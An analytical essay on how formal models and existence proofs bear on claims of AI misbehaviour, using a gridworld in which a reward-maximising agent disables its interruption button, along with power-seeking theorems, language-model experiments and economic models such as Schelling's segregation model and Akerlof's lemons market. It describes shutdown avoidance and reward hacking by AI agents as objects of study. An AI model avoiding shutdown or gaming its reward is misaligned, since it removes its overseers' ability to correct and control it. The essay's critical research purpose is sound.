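# What Formal Models and Existence Proofs of AI Misbehaviour Establish

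## What a proof of possible misbehaviour claims, and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial agents that do what the people responsible for them intend. In the mathematical part of the field, researchers define a small artificial world, place an agent in it and prove something about how the agent acts. In several of their best-known results, the agent misbehaves by gathering power, preventing its own shutdown, exploiting a mistake in its reward, or interfering with the process that produces the reward.

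People cite proofs of possible misbehaviour to support claims ranging from "this could happen" to "that system did it, and here is why". A proof can fully establish the first claim while giving almost no support to the second. Telling these claims apart requires some terms, which one very small model is enough to introduce.

### An agent, a corridor and a button

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a warehouse floor divided into cells. An agent must walk from its starting cell to a goal cell through a narrow corridor, where the operators often need to switch it off so that it does not collide with other workers. One cell in the corridor, the interruption tile, represents these shutdowns. When the agent enters the tile, there is a 50% chance that it is held there until the episode ends at step 100. Stepping on a button elsewhere on the floor disables the tile.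 Reaching the goal earns 50 points, and each step subtracts one.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gives 8 steps for the direct route on the same grid and 12 for the detour over the button. The detour therefore earns 50 − 12 = 38 points every time. The direct route earns 50 − 8 = 42 points half the time and −100 the other half, when the agent stands frozen while the clock runs, so it averages −29. An agent that maximises its expected points therefore disables its off switch, although its reward depends only on the goal and the clock, not on its survival.

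The grid is an example of a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning where agents learn from numerical rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which an MDP has five parts. The first two are a set of states (here, where the agent stands, whether the tile still works and whether the tile has caught the agent) and a set of actions (left, right, up, down). Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step, and a discount factor sets how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest possible expected total reward.

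Results in this field often depend on discounting. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts for γ<sup>*t*</sup> of its face value. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) equivalently interprets discounting as a probability of 1 − γ, at every step, that the agent permanently enters a state without reward. Leike and colleagues' grid has no discounting. If we add it, the detour to the button is worth taking only when γ<sup>4</sup> is greater than ½, or γ is above roughly 0.84, because the button doubles the agent's chance of reaching the goal but delays its arrival by four steps. The penalty for each step barely changes this threshold. An agent with a lower γ walks straight onto the tile.

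The designers wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, but the points leave this out. Leike and colleagues therefore keep a second score, the performance function, which the agent never observes. On this grid it equals the reward on episodes without an interruption, where the direct route scores higher, 42 to 38. The visible points are a proxy reward, which is a reward the agent receives in place of the objective its designers care about.

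The result is a small theorem, and theorems in this field are conditional. If the floor has this layout, the tile these odds and the reward these values, and if the agent maximises its expected undiscounted total, then it presses the button. The proof shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold for a real warehouse robot. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) raises this point against the well-known theorems on power-seeking, which assume an agent that maximises, or that training has pushed to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards, a fairly specific kind of goal.

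An assumption is decisive if removing it makes the result fail. In the grid, the assumption that stepping on the button carries no penalty is decisive. The route over the button scores 38 and the direct route scores −29, so a penalty of more than 67 points would make the direct route the best one.

### Four claims of rising strength

Write *M*(*a*) for "agent *a* misbehaves", in whatever sense a given model defines. Four claims are then easy to run together.

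| Claim | In words | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Existence claim | Some agent misbehaves | ∃*a* *M*(*a*) |
| Prevalence claim | Most agents in a defined set misbehave | The share of agents *a* in set *S* with *M*(*a*), under a stated weighting, is above ½ |
| Training claim | An agent trained by method *T* probably misbehaves | Pr(*M*(*a*)), for *a* produced by *T*, is high |
| Case claim | This deployed system misbehaves, for this reason | *M*(*a*₀), and *M*(*a*₀) because of *C* |

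An existence claim needs only one example, and the grid provides it. Such a claim is easy to prove but still useful, because one example refutes the claim that there are none. Anyone who believes a machine would disable its off switch only if somebody had built a survival drive into it has to explain the 67 points.

The meaning of "some" depends on what it ranges over, though. In the grid proof, it ranges over every agent that one can define mathematically. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, sets out the case for danger in sentences such as "some capable, misaligned AI systems will seek power", where it ranges over machines that people will in fact build. Although the two claims have the same grammar, getting from the first to the second requires the further premise that somebody builds a machine that fits the model's assumptions.

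To make a prevalence claim, one has to name a population and a way of weighting its members, then show that the misbehaviour does not depend on the one example chosen. The choice of weighting can greatly affect the result. In the warehouse example, suppose the penalty for stepping on the button varies. If penalties are spread evenly between 0 and 100 points, the optimal policy presses the button for 67% of the resulting reward functions. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, it does so for fewer than 7%, even though the corridor, the tile and the agent are the same. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), the paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues that began much of the modern work on this question, says that an optimal policy "tends to" take an action when that action is optimal for most reward functions. The paper leaves the translation to learned, real-world policies for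 future work.

That translation produces a claim about training, so it needs a premise about how training selects agents. Nobody picks a reward function at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this with an example about himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he came close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of permutations of his values that favour crime, but it does not make him any more likely to have become a criminal.

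The example works because his upbringing was relevant to the choice he faced. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider a situation where an agent's training would not be relevant. They agree that a result about most reward functions does not immediately carry over to trained agents, since training shapes goals and may not even produce an agent that optimises the training reward. Their proof concerns a new situation from which the agent can reach none of the states it met in training. Rewards for the unvisited states can then be reshuffled freely and still fit everything the agent did in training. To conclude that the agent probably avoids shutdown, they also assume that it has learned a goal at all, that this goal is a random draw from those compatible with its training, that states and actions are finite in number, that rewards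 are never negative, and that the discount factor is high. Much of the disagreement with Thorstad is therefore about whether what an agent learns in familiar states constrains what it values in unfamiliar ones. It would not for a lookup table, but it very plausibly does for a system trained on most of what people have written, though how far is an empirical question.

The warehouse gives a small experimental example of the same gap, since two learning algorithms with the same optimal policy behaved differently after training. Leike and colleagues trained both on their grids for a million steps per run. A2C learned to press the button, and Rainbow did not. Both used a discount factor of 0.99, well above the threshold of 0.84, so short-sightedness does not explain the difference. The difference comes from how moves are recorded. When the tile overrides the agent's move, Rainbow records the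 move that took place instead of the one the agent proposed, so the lost points never count against heading for the goal. The researchers had to make a small change to their code to get this behaviour.

A case claim concerns a single named system and adds a cause for its behaviour. Philosophers of science call this a how-actually explanation, and it needs evidence about the system itself. Gallego gave language models the warehouse problem, describing the layout and the mechanics but not mentioning safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the 12-step route over the button in each of the three baseline set-ups, while Gemini 3 Flash rarely pressed it. Claude's route matches the calculation, but the model might have taken it because it treats buttons in puzzles as things to press. One could test this by lowering the tile's chance of interrupting the system. Below about 2.8%, the detour is no longer worthwhile,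 so a system that presses the button for the reason in the theorem should stop pressing it.

An agent's score can mislead about the reasons for its behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran the same grid as text, with a limit of 50 steps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden performance function, about as high as an agent can score, so by that measure it appeared safely interruptible. But when the researchers read its reasoning, they found that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect, walked onto it on purpose, and, after being frozen, concluded that the item "must have been picked up". Low scores can mislead in the same way. GPT-4.1-mini averaged −45.92, which under a 50-step limit means that it hardly ever reached the goal, with or without the button. Its score reflects incompetence and is no evidence that it defends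 itself against shutdown.

Each of the four claims commits a speaker to more about real systems than the one before. The stronger claims all imply that at least one misbehaving agent exists, but a claim need not imply the one before it. For example, a training method could reliably produce misbehaving agents from a population in which such agents are rare. An investigator can also establish a case claim from logs, without any theorem.

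The table also leaves out severity. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He observes that money would help him with many of his projects, but he still does not rob banks. A proof about *M*(*a*) establishes only as much harm as the definition of *M* includes, which may be no more than an agent stepping on a button in a corridor when its designers did not want it to.

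### Possibility proofs and impossibility theorems

A possibility proof exhibits an agent that misbehaves. An impossibility theorem looks like a different kind of result: it lists several conditions, each of them attractive, and proves that no agent meets them all. With four conditions the form is

¬∃*a* (*A* ∧ *B* ∧ *C* ∧ *D*).

Now take any agent that meets *A*, *B* and *C*. By the theorem it cannot also meet *D*. So the same statement can be written as

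∀*a* ((*A* ∧ *B* ∧ *C*) → ¬*D*),

and the two are logically equivalent. If *D* happens to be the safety condition, what sounded like a limit on engineers is also a universal statement about misbehaviour: every agent that meets *A* to *C* violates *D*.

The warehouse example fits this form. Let *A* be the condition that the agent maximises its expected undiscounted reward, *B* that the reward is 50 for reaching the goal, −1 per step, and nothing else, *C* that the floor has the given layout with a 50% tile, and *D* that the agent does not press the button. Every agent that meets *A* to *C* presses the button, so no agent meets all four. The calculation therefore proves an existence claim, that there is a floor plan and a reward for which this happens, and a universal claim, that every reward-maximiser in that world presses the button.

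A possibility proof usually establishes less than an impossibility theorem. Showing that some agent meets *A*, *B* and *C* but violates *D* leaves open the possibility that a better-designed agent meets all four. An impossibility theorem rules this out, so finding such an agent would mean the proof contains an error. But to use the theorem as a proof of possible misbehaviour, one must also show that at least one agent meets *A* to *C*. If none can, "Every agent that meets *A* to *C* misbehaves" is vacuously true. The warehouse example has such an agent, because a finite grid with a time limit always has an optimal policy.

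The logic also doesn't single out *D* as the condition to give up. It shows only that no agent can meet all four. Rainbow left the button alone and gave up *A*. A penalty of more than 67 points for pressing the button gives up *B*, and a tile that interrupts one visit in a hundred gives up *C*. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of such theorems, similarly describes them as results that guide further effort but do not themselves point to solutions. These ways out are not equally good, since a penalty protects the off switch only if the designer knew beforehand that the button existed.

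## How-possibly and how-actually explanation

An existence claim can explain something even when it concerns no real machine. For anyone who thought that only a built-in survival drive could make a machine disable its off switch, the warehouse calculation explains how this could happen without one. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation, which describes how something could happen without claiming that it did or will happen that way. They have disagreed since the 1950s about whether it is an explanation in its own right or only a first step towards one.

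### The fielder on the platform

William Dray (1957), in *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, introduced how-possibly explanation with a story from a magazine column. A radio announcer describes a fly ball that is about to hit high on the centre-field fence, then reports that the fielder has caught it. Listeners who know that the fence is twenty feet high cannot work out how. The fielder had run up the ladder of the scorekeeper's platform at the back of centre field.

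The listeners wanted to know how the catch could have happened given the height of the fence, and the platform removes their reason for thinking it impossible. The answer contains no law about fielders and ladders and no motive for the climb. It also does not show that the catch was bound to happen, since the fielder could have reached the platform and dropped the ball. Dray contrasts this kind of explanation with explaining "why-necessarily", which must overcome the presumption that the event need not have happened. He holds that the two answer different questions, so a how-possibly explanation can be complete when it names just one necessary condition that nobody had suspected, and anyone who then demands sufficient conditions is asking something else.

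In another of his examples, the event to be explained involves no human choice. A holidaymaker hears that an avalanche has destroyed his usual resort and protests that those hills never get enough snow for a decent day's skiing. An account of that year's exceptionally severe winter answers his objection.

Dray was attacking the covering-law model of explanation, on which explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and the conditions that held beforehand. Carl Hempel, the model's best-known defender, replied that an answer like the platform only prompts the further question of why the event happened. Dray had already granted part of this, writing that it always makes sense to ask why after a how-possibly answer, whereas someone who knows why a thing happened cannot sensibly ask how it could be so. He did not think this made the how-possibly answer defective, and when he returned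 to the objections in 1968 he made only minor concessions.

*On the Physical Explanation for Quantum Computational Speedup* (2013) quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon on a DC-9 that crashed on take-off in a snowstorm at Denver. Salmon wondered how the plane could have flipped over, and news reports offered two explanations. He counted both as satisfactory answers to that question, although nobody yet knew why the plane had actually flipped. Hempel is right that an accident investigator could not stop there, because the investigator needs a how-actually explanation, with evidence about that aircraft. But someone who had thought that an airliner cannot flip over on take-off would have learned from either explanation that it can.

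### Short of evidence, or different in kind

Several philosophers of biology take a view closer to Hempel's. Pearson (2018), in *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology*, begins with Robert Brandon, who holds that how-possibly and how-actually explanations differ in their evidence. Brandon's ideally complete explanation of an adaptation needs evidence that selection acted on the trait, an ecological reason for the selection, evidence that the trait is heritable, information on the population's structure, and information on which form of the trait came first. A biologist who has only some of these has explained how the trait could have arisen.

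David Resnik (1991) likewise regards a how-possibly explanation as a how-actually explanation that lacks enough evidence. He values such explanations for the research they suggest, and thinks they can become how-actually explanations as that research proceeds. Pearson observes that most of Resnik's own examples fall short because they omit some of the factors at work, rather than because they lack evidence.

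Patrick Forber (2010) disagrees, and distinguishes two kinds of how-possibly explanation. A global one shows what the general constraints of a domain allow. One example is a standard population genetics model of an allele (a version of a gene) that harms people who inherit two copies but benefits people who inherit one. People with one copy have a fitness of 1, people with none a fitness of 1 − *s*, and people with two a fitness of 1 − *t*. Selection then holds the allele at a frequency of *s*/(*s* + *t*). Even if nobody with two copies survives to reproduce, so that *t* = 1, the allele stays at about 9% when *s* is 0.1. The model describes no particular population, but it shows that selection need not eliminate a lethal allele.

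A local how-possibly explanation shows what is compatible with the known facts about one case. For example, before anyone had checked whether carriers of the allele for sickle-cell disease resist malaria, biologists could conjecture that malaria kept the allele common in a population by killing enough non-carriers. This was compatible with what they knew about how common the allele was and how people inherit it. Forber is content to call such accounts "just-so stories" about a lineage, provided that everyone recognises them as such. Biologists later found evidence for the malaria conjecture, so they now have a how-actually explanation.

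Forber distinguishes both kinds of how-possibly explanation from how-actually explanation because they show that an outcome is consistent with a body of information, either general or about one case. Several incompatible accounts can all be consistent with the same information. A how-actually explanation requires choosing one of them, and more proofs of consistency cannot settle that choice. Possibility still matters to testing because it determines which hypotheses count as genuine rivals. A global explanation is even further from a how-actually explanation, since there is no particular lineage for the evidence to be about.

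The warehouse calculation is global in this sense. It establishes what reward maximisation leads to under stated rules, and there is no actual robot whose history could confirm it. Gallego's experiment raises a local question, which is why Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the long route over the button. The route and the points are on record, but it is a conjecture that the model took the route because it scores more.

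Pearson thinks Forber ties completeness too closely to formal models. He argues that some how-possibly explanations show whether a general strategy of explanation suits a phenomenon, and that they are complete for that purpose. Pearson's example is Wilhelm His, a nineteenth-century biologist who built crude physical models of how animals develop. A strategy can be sound even when one use of it fails. The warehouse result fits Pearson's description well, because it gives researchers a reason to look at rewards as well as built-in drives when a machine resists shutdown, whatever they then find in a given machine.

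### A claim that an explanation is possible

So far "how-possibly explanation" has covered both a model and the conclusion somebody draws from it. Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, pulls these apart. A how-possibly explanation is a claim that a certain explanation is possible, and a model is evidence for the claim. With ♦ for "it is possible that", the claim has the form

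♦(*p* because *q*).

Verreault-Julien's thesis, *Understanding With Models* (2019), compares this with earlier accounts. On his reading, Dray applies the diamond only to *p*, giving ♦*p*, because *c*. For example, the catch was possible, because there was a platform. The position of the diamond matters for the off switch. Nobody doubts that a robot can disable its own off switch, since a wheel could roll over the button by accident. The warehouse dispute is over whether a robot could do it because it maximises a reward that leaves shutdown out.

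Separating the model from the claim also answers an objection by Raphael van Riel, who asks how models can tell us what is possible when many successful ones describe things that could not exist. Physicists, for example, model water both as a collection of particles and as a continuous medium, and it cannot be both. Verreault-Julien replies that the diamond (the possibility operator) applies to the claim about the world, not to the model's assumptions. The claim about robots therefore does not require a real warehouse to match the model, in which the floor consists of a few square cells and time passes in whole steps.

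Anyone who gives this reply has to explain why the model is good evidence for the claim, and Verreault-Julien deliberately takes no position on this. A critic can therefore accept a proof about a grid and still ask how it is relevant to robots.

A closer resemblance between model and target would not show that the model gives the actual explanation either. Verreault-Julien (2023) argues in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain* that a simple model may accurately represent both the thing to be explained and the proposed cause and still provide only a how-possibly explanation. Gallego's experiment is close to such a case, because Claude received the warehouse problem itself and a habit of pressing buttons could still explain its route.

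Models can also provide evidence that something is impossible. A physicist who models a perpetual motion machine under the actual laws of nature learns why it cannot run. Verreault-Julien writes this kind of impossibility as ¬♦(*p* because *q*) and considers evidence for it as valuable as evidence of possibility, particularly when people had believed otherwise.

### Showing that, and showing how

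Someone can know that a thing is possible and still have no idea how. In *How to Explain How-Possibly*, Brainard (2020) judges accounts of how-possibly explanation by whether they can accommodate this. On Brainard's own account, a how-possibly explanation must be a potential explanation of why the thing is so, and must also relieve an "imaginative frustration" by letting someone picture how the thing might come about when they couldn't before.

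Some existence proofs in mathematics are non-constructive, meaning they establish that something exists without producing it. One such proof shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2<sup>√2</sup> is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives √2<sup>2</sup>, which is 2, so that is an example. One of the two cases must hold, so the claim is true, but the proof does not show which one does.

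A proof about misbehaviour can take the same form. Suppose the warehouse operators do not know about the button, but do know that some policy averages 38 points on their floor and that no policy can average more than −29 while the interruption tile works. An optimal policy must average at least 38, so the operators can conclude that an optimal agent will get round their off switch, but not how. By Brainard's standard, they have shown that the misbehaviour is possible without explaining how it is possible. They also cannot attach a penalty to the button until they find it. The calculation in the warehouse example, by contrast, is constructive because it gives the route.

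Economists have had this argument about their most famous existence theorem. In 1954 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that an economy that satisfies certain conditions has a set of prices at which supply meets demand in every market at once. The proof is purely mathematical and does not describe how markets would reach those prices. The economist Frank Hahn called the theory "strong on equilibrium and very weak on how it comes about".

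Verreault-Julien nevertheless classes the theorem as a mathematical how-possibly explanation, because it shows how the existence of an equilibrium depends on the assumptions, for instance that production has no increasing returns to scale. Whether it would meet Brainard's condition depends partly on the audience, since the same proof may relieve a trained economist's frustration and leave a newcomer as baffled as before. For an engineer, the useful distinction is the narrower one between proofs that show the mechanism of a failure and proofs that show only that one exists.

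### Possible for all we know, or possible regardless

The diamond in ♦(*p* because *q*) can be read in more than one way. *How-possibly explanations in economics* (Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien, 2021) distinguishes epistemic from objective possibility. An explanation is epistemically possible if nothing we know about the actual world rules it out. It is objectively possible if things could be as it describes, whether or not they are.

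Their example of epistemic possibility is Paul Krugman's work on trade. Economists had long explained trade by comparative advantage, the theory that countries trade because they differ, for example in technology. It could not explain why similar countries sell each other similar goods, such as cars. In 1979 Krugman built a simple model in which economies of scale lead countries to trade even when they have the same tastes, technology and resources. Nothing economists then knew ruled this out as the real cause, so it became a candidate for testing. When Krugman won the Nobel prize in economics in 2008, the committee acknowledged that tests of the model's predictions had given mixed results. Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien conclude that he did not receive the prize for a how-actually explanation.

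A candidate explanation can fail because its supposed cause is absent, or because the cause is present but does not account for the difference in question. Critics made the second complaint about Krugman's 1991 model of economic geography. Economies of scale and transport costs might explain why industry gathers instead of spreading out, but not why it gathers in one particular place rather than another.

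The example of objective possibility is a 2002 simulation by Robert Axelrod and colleagues. Groups of four played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating although all would do better if everyone cooperated. In one version, the groups changed at random every round. In another, players had fixed locations and neighbours. In a third, the simulation drew the groups at random at the start and kept them for the whole run. Populations with permanent random partners did as well on average as those with fixed neighbours, and both did better than populations whose partners kept changing.

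Earlier researchers had assumed, at least implicitly, that cooperation requires geographic clustering. Axelrod and colleagues wanted to contradict that assumption, and one simulated population that cooperated in a stable random network was enough to do so. People in 2002 did not live in such networks, so the result was epistemically impossible as an explanation of any cooperation that then existed. It would still contradict the assumption even if no such network had ever formed.

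The warehouse theorem resembles Axelrod's simulation when someone uses it to refute the belief that only a survival drive leads to shutdown avoidance. When someone offers it as a candidate explanation of what Claude did, it resembles Krugman's model, and facts about how Claude works can rule that explanation out. The two uses call for different criticism. The objection that no real system maximises reward weakens the explanation but not the refutation.

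*Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling* (Verreault-Julien, 2023) describes a problem with epistemic possibility. The less we know, the more is epistemically possible, so an explanation could seem to gain value from ignorance alone. Researchers can trace only part of what happens inside a large neural network, so many motives are compatible with any one strange action. Proposing another motive adds little unless it predicts something the others do not.

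Epistemic possibility does not guarantee objective possibility. For example, before someone proves an impossibility theorem, an agent that meets all its conditions may be possible for all anyone knows, even though no such agent could exist.

### Whether anything goes

A fanciful story isn't always enough, even for a model that only has to show that something is possible. Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien argue that a possibility claim is true or false like any other, once its author has said which kind of possibility is meant. They illustrate this with General Motors, which discontinued its electric car, the EV1, in 2002. It is logically possible that the company did so under pressure from the Catholic organisation Opus Dei, because the story contains no contradiction, but it is not economically possible, because Opus Dei lacked the economic influence to make a major company drop a viable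 project. Logical possibility excludes very little, so saying that something is logically possible is seldom informative.

A long dispute over Arrow and Debreu's theorem concerns the same question. Mark Blaug complained that economists had turned an economic problem into a mathematical one about a virtual economy. Wade Hands answered that a perfectly competitive economy, though it has never existed and never will, breaks no law of logic or nature, and that a few real sectors, such as agriculture, come close to it. Both accept the proof but disagree about whether the possibility it establishes is merely mathematical or has some bearing on economies.

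This answer to the worry is right, but it explains only what makes a claim of possibility true, not how to find out whether it is true. Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien explicitly set aside the question of how we know that something is economically possible. Background knowledge is enough in the Opus Dei case, but we have much less of it about machines that nobody has built yet.

### Kinds of possibility in alignment theorems

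For an artificial agent, the weakest claim is again that misbehaviour is logically possible. An existence proof may range over every policy that one can define, which includes almost any behaviour. For any sequence of actions, however harmful, one can define a reward that gives one point for each step that follows it, and an agent that maximises this reward will carry out the sequence. So it is trivial that some reward function makes misbehaviour optimal. The warehouse result is more informative because it uses a reward that an engineer might really write.

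A stronger claim is that some computer program could behave as the theorem describes. No program can exactly compute the choices of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, which weighs every computable environment that fits its experience. A theorem about AIXI therefore needs a further argument, usually about approximations, before it applies to any machine. Even a computable policy may take far too long to calculate in practice, as perfect play in chess does.

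The claim that training could produce the agent is stronger still. Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms in the warehouse, and A2C learned the optimal policy but Rainbow did not. Whether training can produce the agent therefore depends on the training method, so a theorem about only rewards and optimal policies cannot establish this claim.

"Could produce" also needs a probability threshold. Engineers usually start a neural network from random weights, so a training run could in principle begin at or near almost any setting of them, including one that already produces misbehaviour. If any chance above zero counts, the claim is therefore nearly as easy to establish as a claim of logical possibility. Requiring a high chance turns it into the training claim.

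The strongest possibility claim, that training can produce an agent, implies the weaker ones, that the agent is computable and involves no contradiction. For impossibility claims, the order of strength is reversed. If four conditions contradict one another, no program or training method can satisfy them all, but one training method's failure to produce an agent rules out very little. Rainbow's failure to learn the detour, for example, does not show that a warehouse agent trained with A2C would also fail to learn it.

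## Schelling's segregation model and Akerlof's market for lemons

Two famous how-possibly explanations from economics are old enough that researchers have tested them as how-actually explanations. In 1970 George Akerlof showed how a market could fail to exist even though buyers value every item more than its owner does. A year later Thomas Schelling showed how a city could become sharply segregated even though all its residents would accept a mixed neighbourhood. Both models are small enough to work through by hand.

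### Stars and zeros

Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) starts with 70 people, 35 stars and 35 zeros, lined up in random order. A person's neighbours are the four people on each side, and everyone wants at least half of their neighbours to be of their own kind. Dissatisfied people move in turn, from left to right, without trying to predict what the others will do. Each squeezes in between two people at the nearest point that meets this demand.

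At the start, 26 people are dissatisfied. The leftmost is the star in second place, which has only one star among its five neighbours. By moving right past six people, it gets two stars among the four neighbours on its left and two among the four on its right, and no nearer point would satisfy it. The next two dissatisfied stars then move in beside it. With + for a star, the first 13 places change like this:

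| Stage | First 13 places |
|---|---|
| Start | `0 + 0 0 0 + + 0 + 0 0 + +` |
| After one move | `0 0 0 0 + + 0 + + 0 0 + +` |
| After two moves | `0 0 0 0 + 0 + + + 0 0 + +` |
| After three moves | `0 0 0 0 0 + + + + 0 0 + +` |

The first three moves produce a block of five zeros and a block of four stars. When everyone has had a turn, eight people are newly dissatisfied because others have moved in or out around them. After those eight move, everyone is content, and the line consists of six solid blocks of 6 to 16 people. On average, 81.5% of a person's neighbours are now of the same kind, although nobody asked for more than half, and 30 of the 70 people have no neighbour of the other kind.

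Wanting at least half of one's neighbours to be of the same type does not make this outcome inevitable. If stars and zeros alternated along the line, everyone would have exactly half their neighbours of their own type, and nobody would move. When the starting order is random, blocks form because each move changes other people's neighbourhoods. A star that leaves a group of zeros makes that place less attractive to the stars still there and its destination more attractive to other stars.

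Schelling then does the same on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, with 138 people placed at random and the other squares vacant. Neighbours are now the people on the eight surrounding squares. Each person again wants at least half of their neighbours to be like them, and a dissatisfied person moves to the nearest vacant square that meets this demand. At the start, on average 53% of a zero's neighbours are zeros and 46% of a star's are stars, and 43 people are dissatisfied. When Schelling works from the centre of the board outwards, the averages rise to about 83% for zeros and 80% for stars, and the share of people with no neighbour of the other kind rises from about 10% to 40%. When he works from the upper left corner instead, that share reaches two-thirds. The order of moves changes the particular pattern much more than its general character.

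The degree of segregation depends heavily on how many like neighbours people want. When they want about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, they end up with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one, which Schelling calls slight segregation. When they want half, the ratio is more than four to one. Segregation does not require hostility towards the other group. In another run, each person wanted three like neighbours out of eight and did not care whether the remaining squares held the other kind or nobody, yet just over 75% of neighbours ended up alike.

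Schelling's model shows that strong segregation can arise without strong prejudice. This undermines the common inference that people in a segregated city must want segregation. A single example on one board is enough to establish this, but it does not show that the residents of any real city are tolerant. Schelling left out organised discrimination and income differences, and he acknowledged that the process he modelled might be less important than either.

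### Did preferences segregate American cities?

Schelling had a real pattern in mind. He noted that every Chicago neighbourhood that was between 25% and 75% nonwhite in 1940 had become entirely nonwhite within ten years. In *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*, the sociologists Bruch and Mare (2006) asked whether the preferences people actually report would produce such segregation.

They suspected that the result depended on how Schelling's agents judge neighbourhoods. These agents have a threshold: a neighbourhood with 25% of their own group is as bad as one with 45%, and one with 50% is as good as one with 100%. Bruch and Mare compared this with a linear preference, where every small increase in the share of one's own group makes a neighbourhood a little more attractive. They simulated a city of 250,000 dwellings, 15% of them vacant, with equal numbers of black and white residents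 spread evenly at the start. Over a million steps, one randomly chosen resident at a time could move. The probability of choosing neighbourhood *j* was

Pr(*j*) = e<sup>β*F*(*x<sub>j</sub>*)</sup> / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> e<sup>β*F*(*x<sub>k</sub>*)</sup>,

where *x* is the share of neighbours from the resident's own group, *F* turns that share into attractiveness, and β sets how much attractiveness counts against chance. They measured segregation by the index of dissimilarity, which is 0 when every district has the same mix as the city and 1 when no district is mixed. Threshold preferences produced high segregation, but with linear preferences the index levelled off at about 0.1.

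Bruch and Mare took their evidence on real preferences from surveys in 1976 and 1992, in which interviewers showed Detroit residents drawings of 15 houses, with the respondent's own in the middle, and asked whether they would move in. In 1976, 71% of white respondents said they would move into a neighbourhood that was 7% black, half into one that was 21% black, 26% into one that was 36% black and 16% into one that was 57% black. Because willingness fell gradually, Bruch and Mare concluded that people respond to small differences. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average would also fall gradually if each person had a sharp threshold but the thresholds varied from person to person. In their simulation, the reported preferences led to far less segregation than Schelling's threshold did, and they concluded that preferences about race might not be enough to explain how segregated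 American cities were.

The paper won three prizes, but its main result was wrong. Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008) rebuilt the simulation in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change* and could not reproduce the result. They wrote the program twice, with different programmers and in different languages, and both versions gave high segregation under linear preferences unless β was very low. The published comparison had set β at 1, and the linear agents mixed because they were choosing largely by chance. At that value, even a threshold agent who finds half the vacancies satisfactory moves to an unsatisfactory one 27% of the time.

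A model with only two neighbourhoods, which Bruch and Mare had used in an appendix and van de Rijt and colleagues then solved, shows why β matters so much. Let *m* be one group's share of the first neighbourhood and, by symmetry, the other group's share of the second. If everyone chooses again each round by the rule above with linear preferences, the next value of *m* is

e<sup>β*m*</sup> / (e<sup>β*m*</sup> + e<sup>β(1−*m*)</sup>).

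An even mix, *m* = ½, stays even from round to round. Near that point, each round multiplies any departure from ½ by β/2, so the departure shrinks when β is below 2 and grows when it is above 2. At β = 3, the neighbourhoods settle at a split of 93 to 7. Bruch and Mare's value of 1 is below 2, so at that value the neighbourhoods return to an even mix.

Bruch and Mare replied in *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation* (2008), reporting an error in their code and withdrawing the conclusion. Their corrected simulation produced high segregation from the preferences in the Detroit survey. They still maintained that the shape of preferences matters, because threshold preferences produce more segregation than linear ones when β is below about 5. Above that, both produce strong segregation, and linear preferences produce it sooner.

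Schelling's refutation would have stood even if the 2006 result had been correct, because it would still be true that people with a mild threshold preference can segregate a city. The dispute was about whether the mechanism works with the preferences people really have, which Schelling's model alone could not settle.

Even the corrected result gives Schelling's explanation only partial support. Schelling's white agents would all accept a neighbourhood that was 36% black, but only about a quarter of white respondents in Detroit said they would in 1976, and fewer than half in 1992. Segregation was very high when Bruch and Mare gave both groups the preferences of white respondents, but the index fell to about 0.1 when they gave both groups the preferences of black respondents, who mostly favoured mixed areas. So the reported preferences are enough to segregate the simulated city, but the white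 preferences behind this result are much stronger than the mild ones that made Schelling's model surprising.

Showing that residents' preferences could produce segregation also doesn't show that they did. The simulations leave out house prices and discrimination by estate agents and lenders. Discrimination alone might have segregated Detroit in the same way, whatever its residents preferred. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a notebook entry, calls the model "extremely beautiful" but denies that it has anything to do with the origins of racial segregation in America. That claim is stronger than the simulations can support, since they compare preferences only with other preferences. Testing it would take historical evidence on who was kept out of which neighbourhoods, and by whom.

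### A market that unravels

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) takes its title from the American word for a bad car. In its example, the quality *x* of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every sale could leave both better off. The owner knows the car's quality, but the buyer knows only the average quality of the cars on offer.

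Suppose the price *p* is between 0 and 2. Only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell, so the cars on offer range in quality from 0 to *p* and average *p*/2. These cars are worth an average of 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p* to a buyer, less than the price. At prices above 2, every car is for sale, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. So no trade takes place at any positive price.

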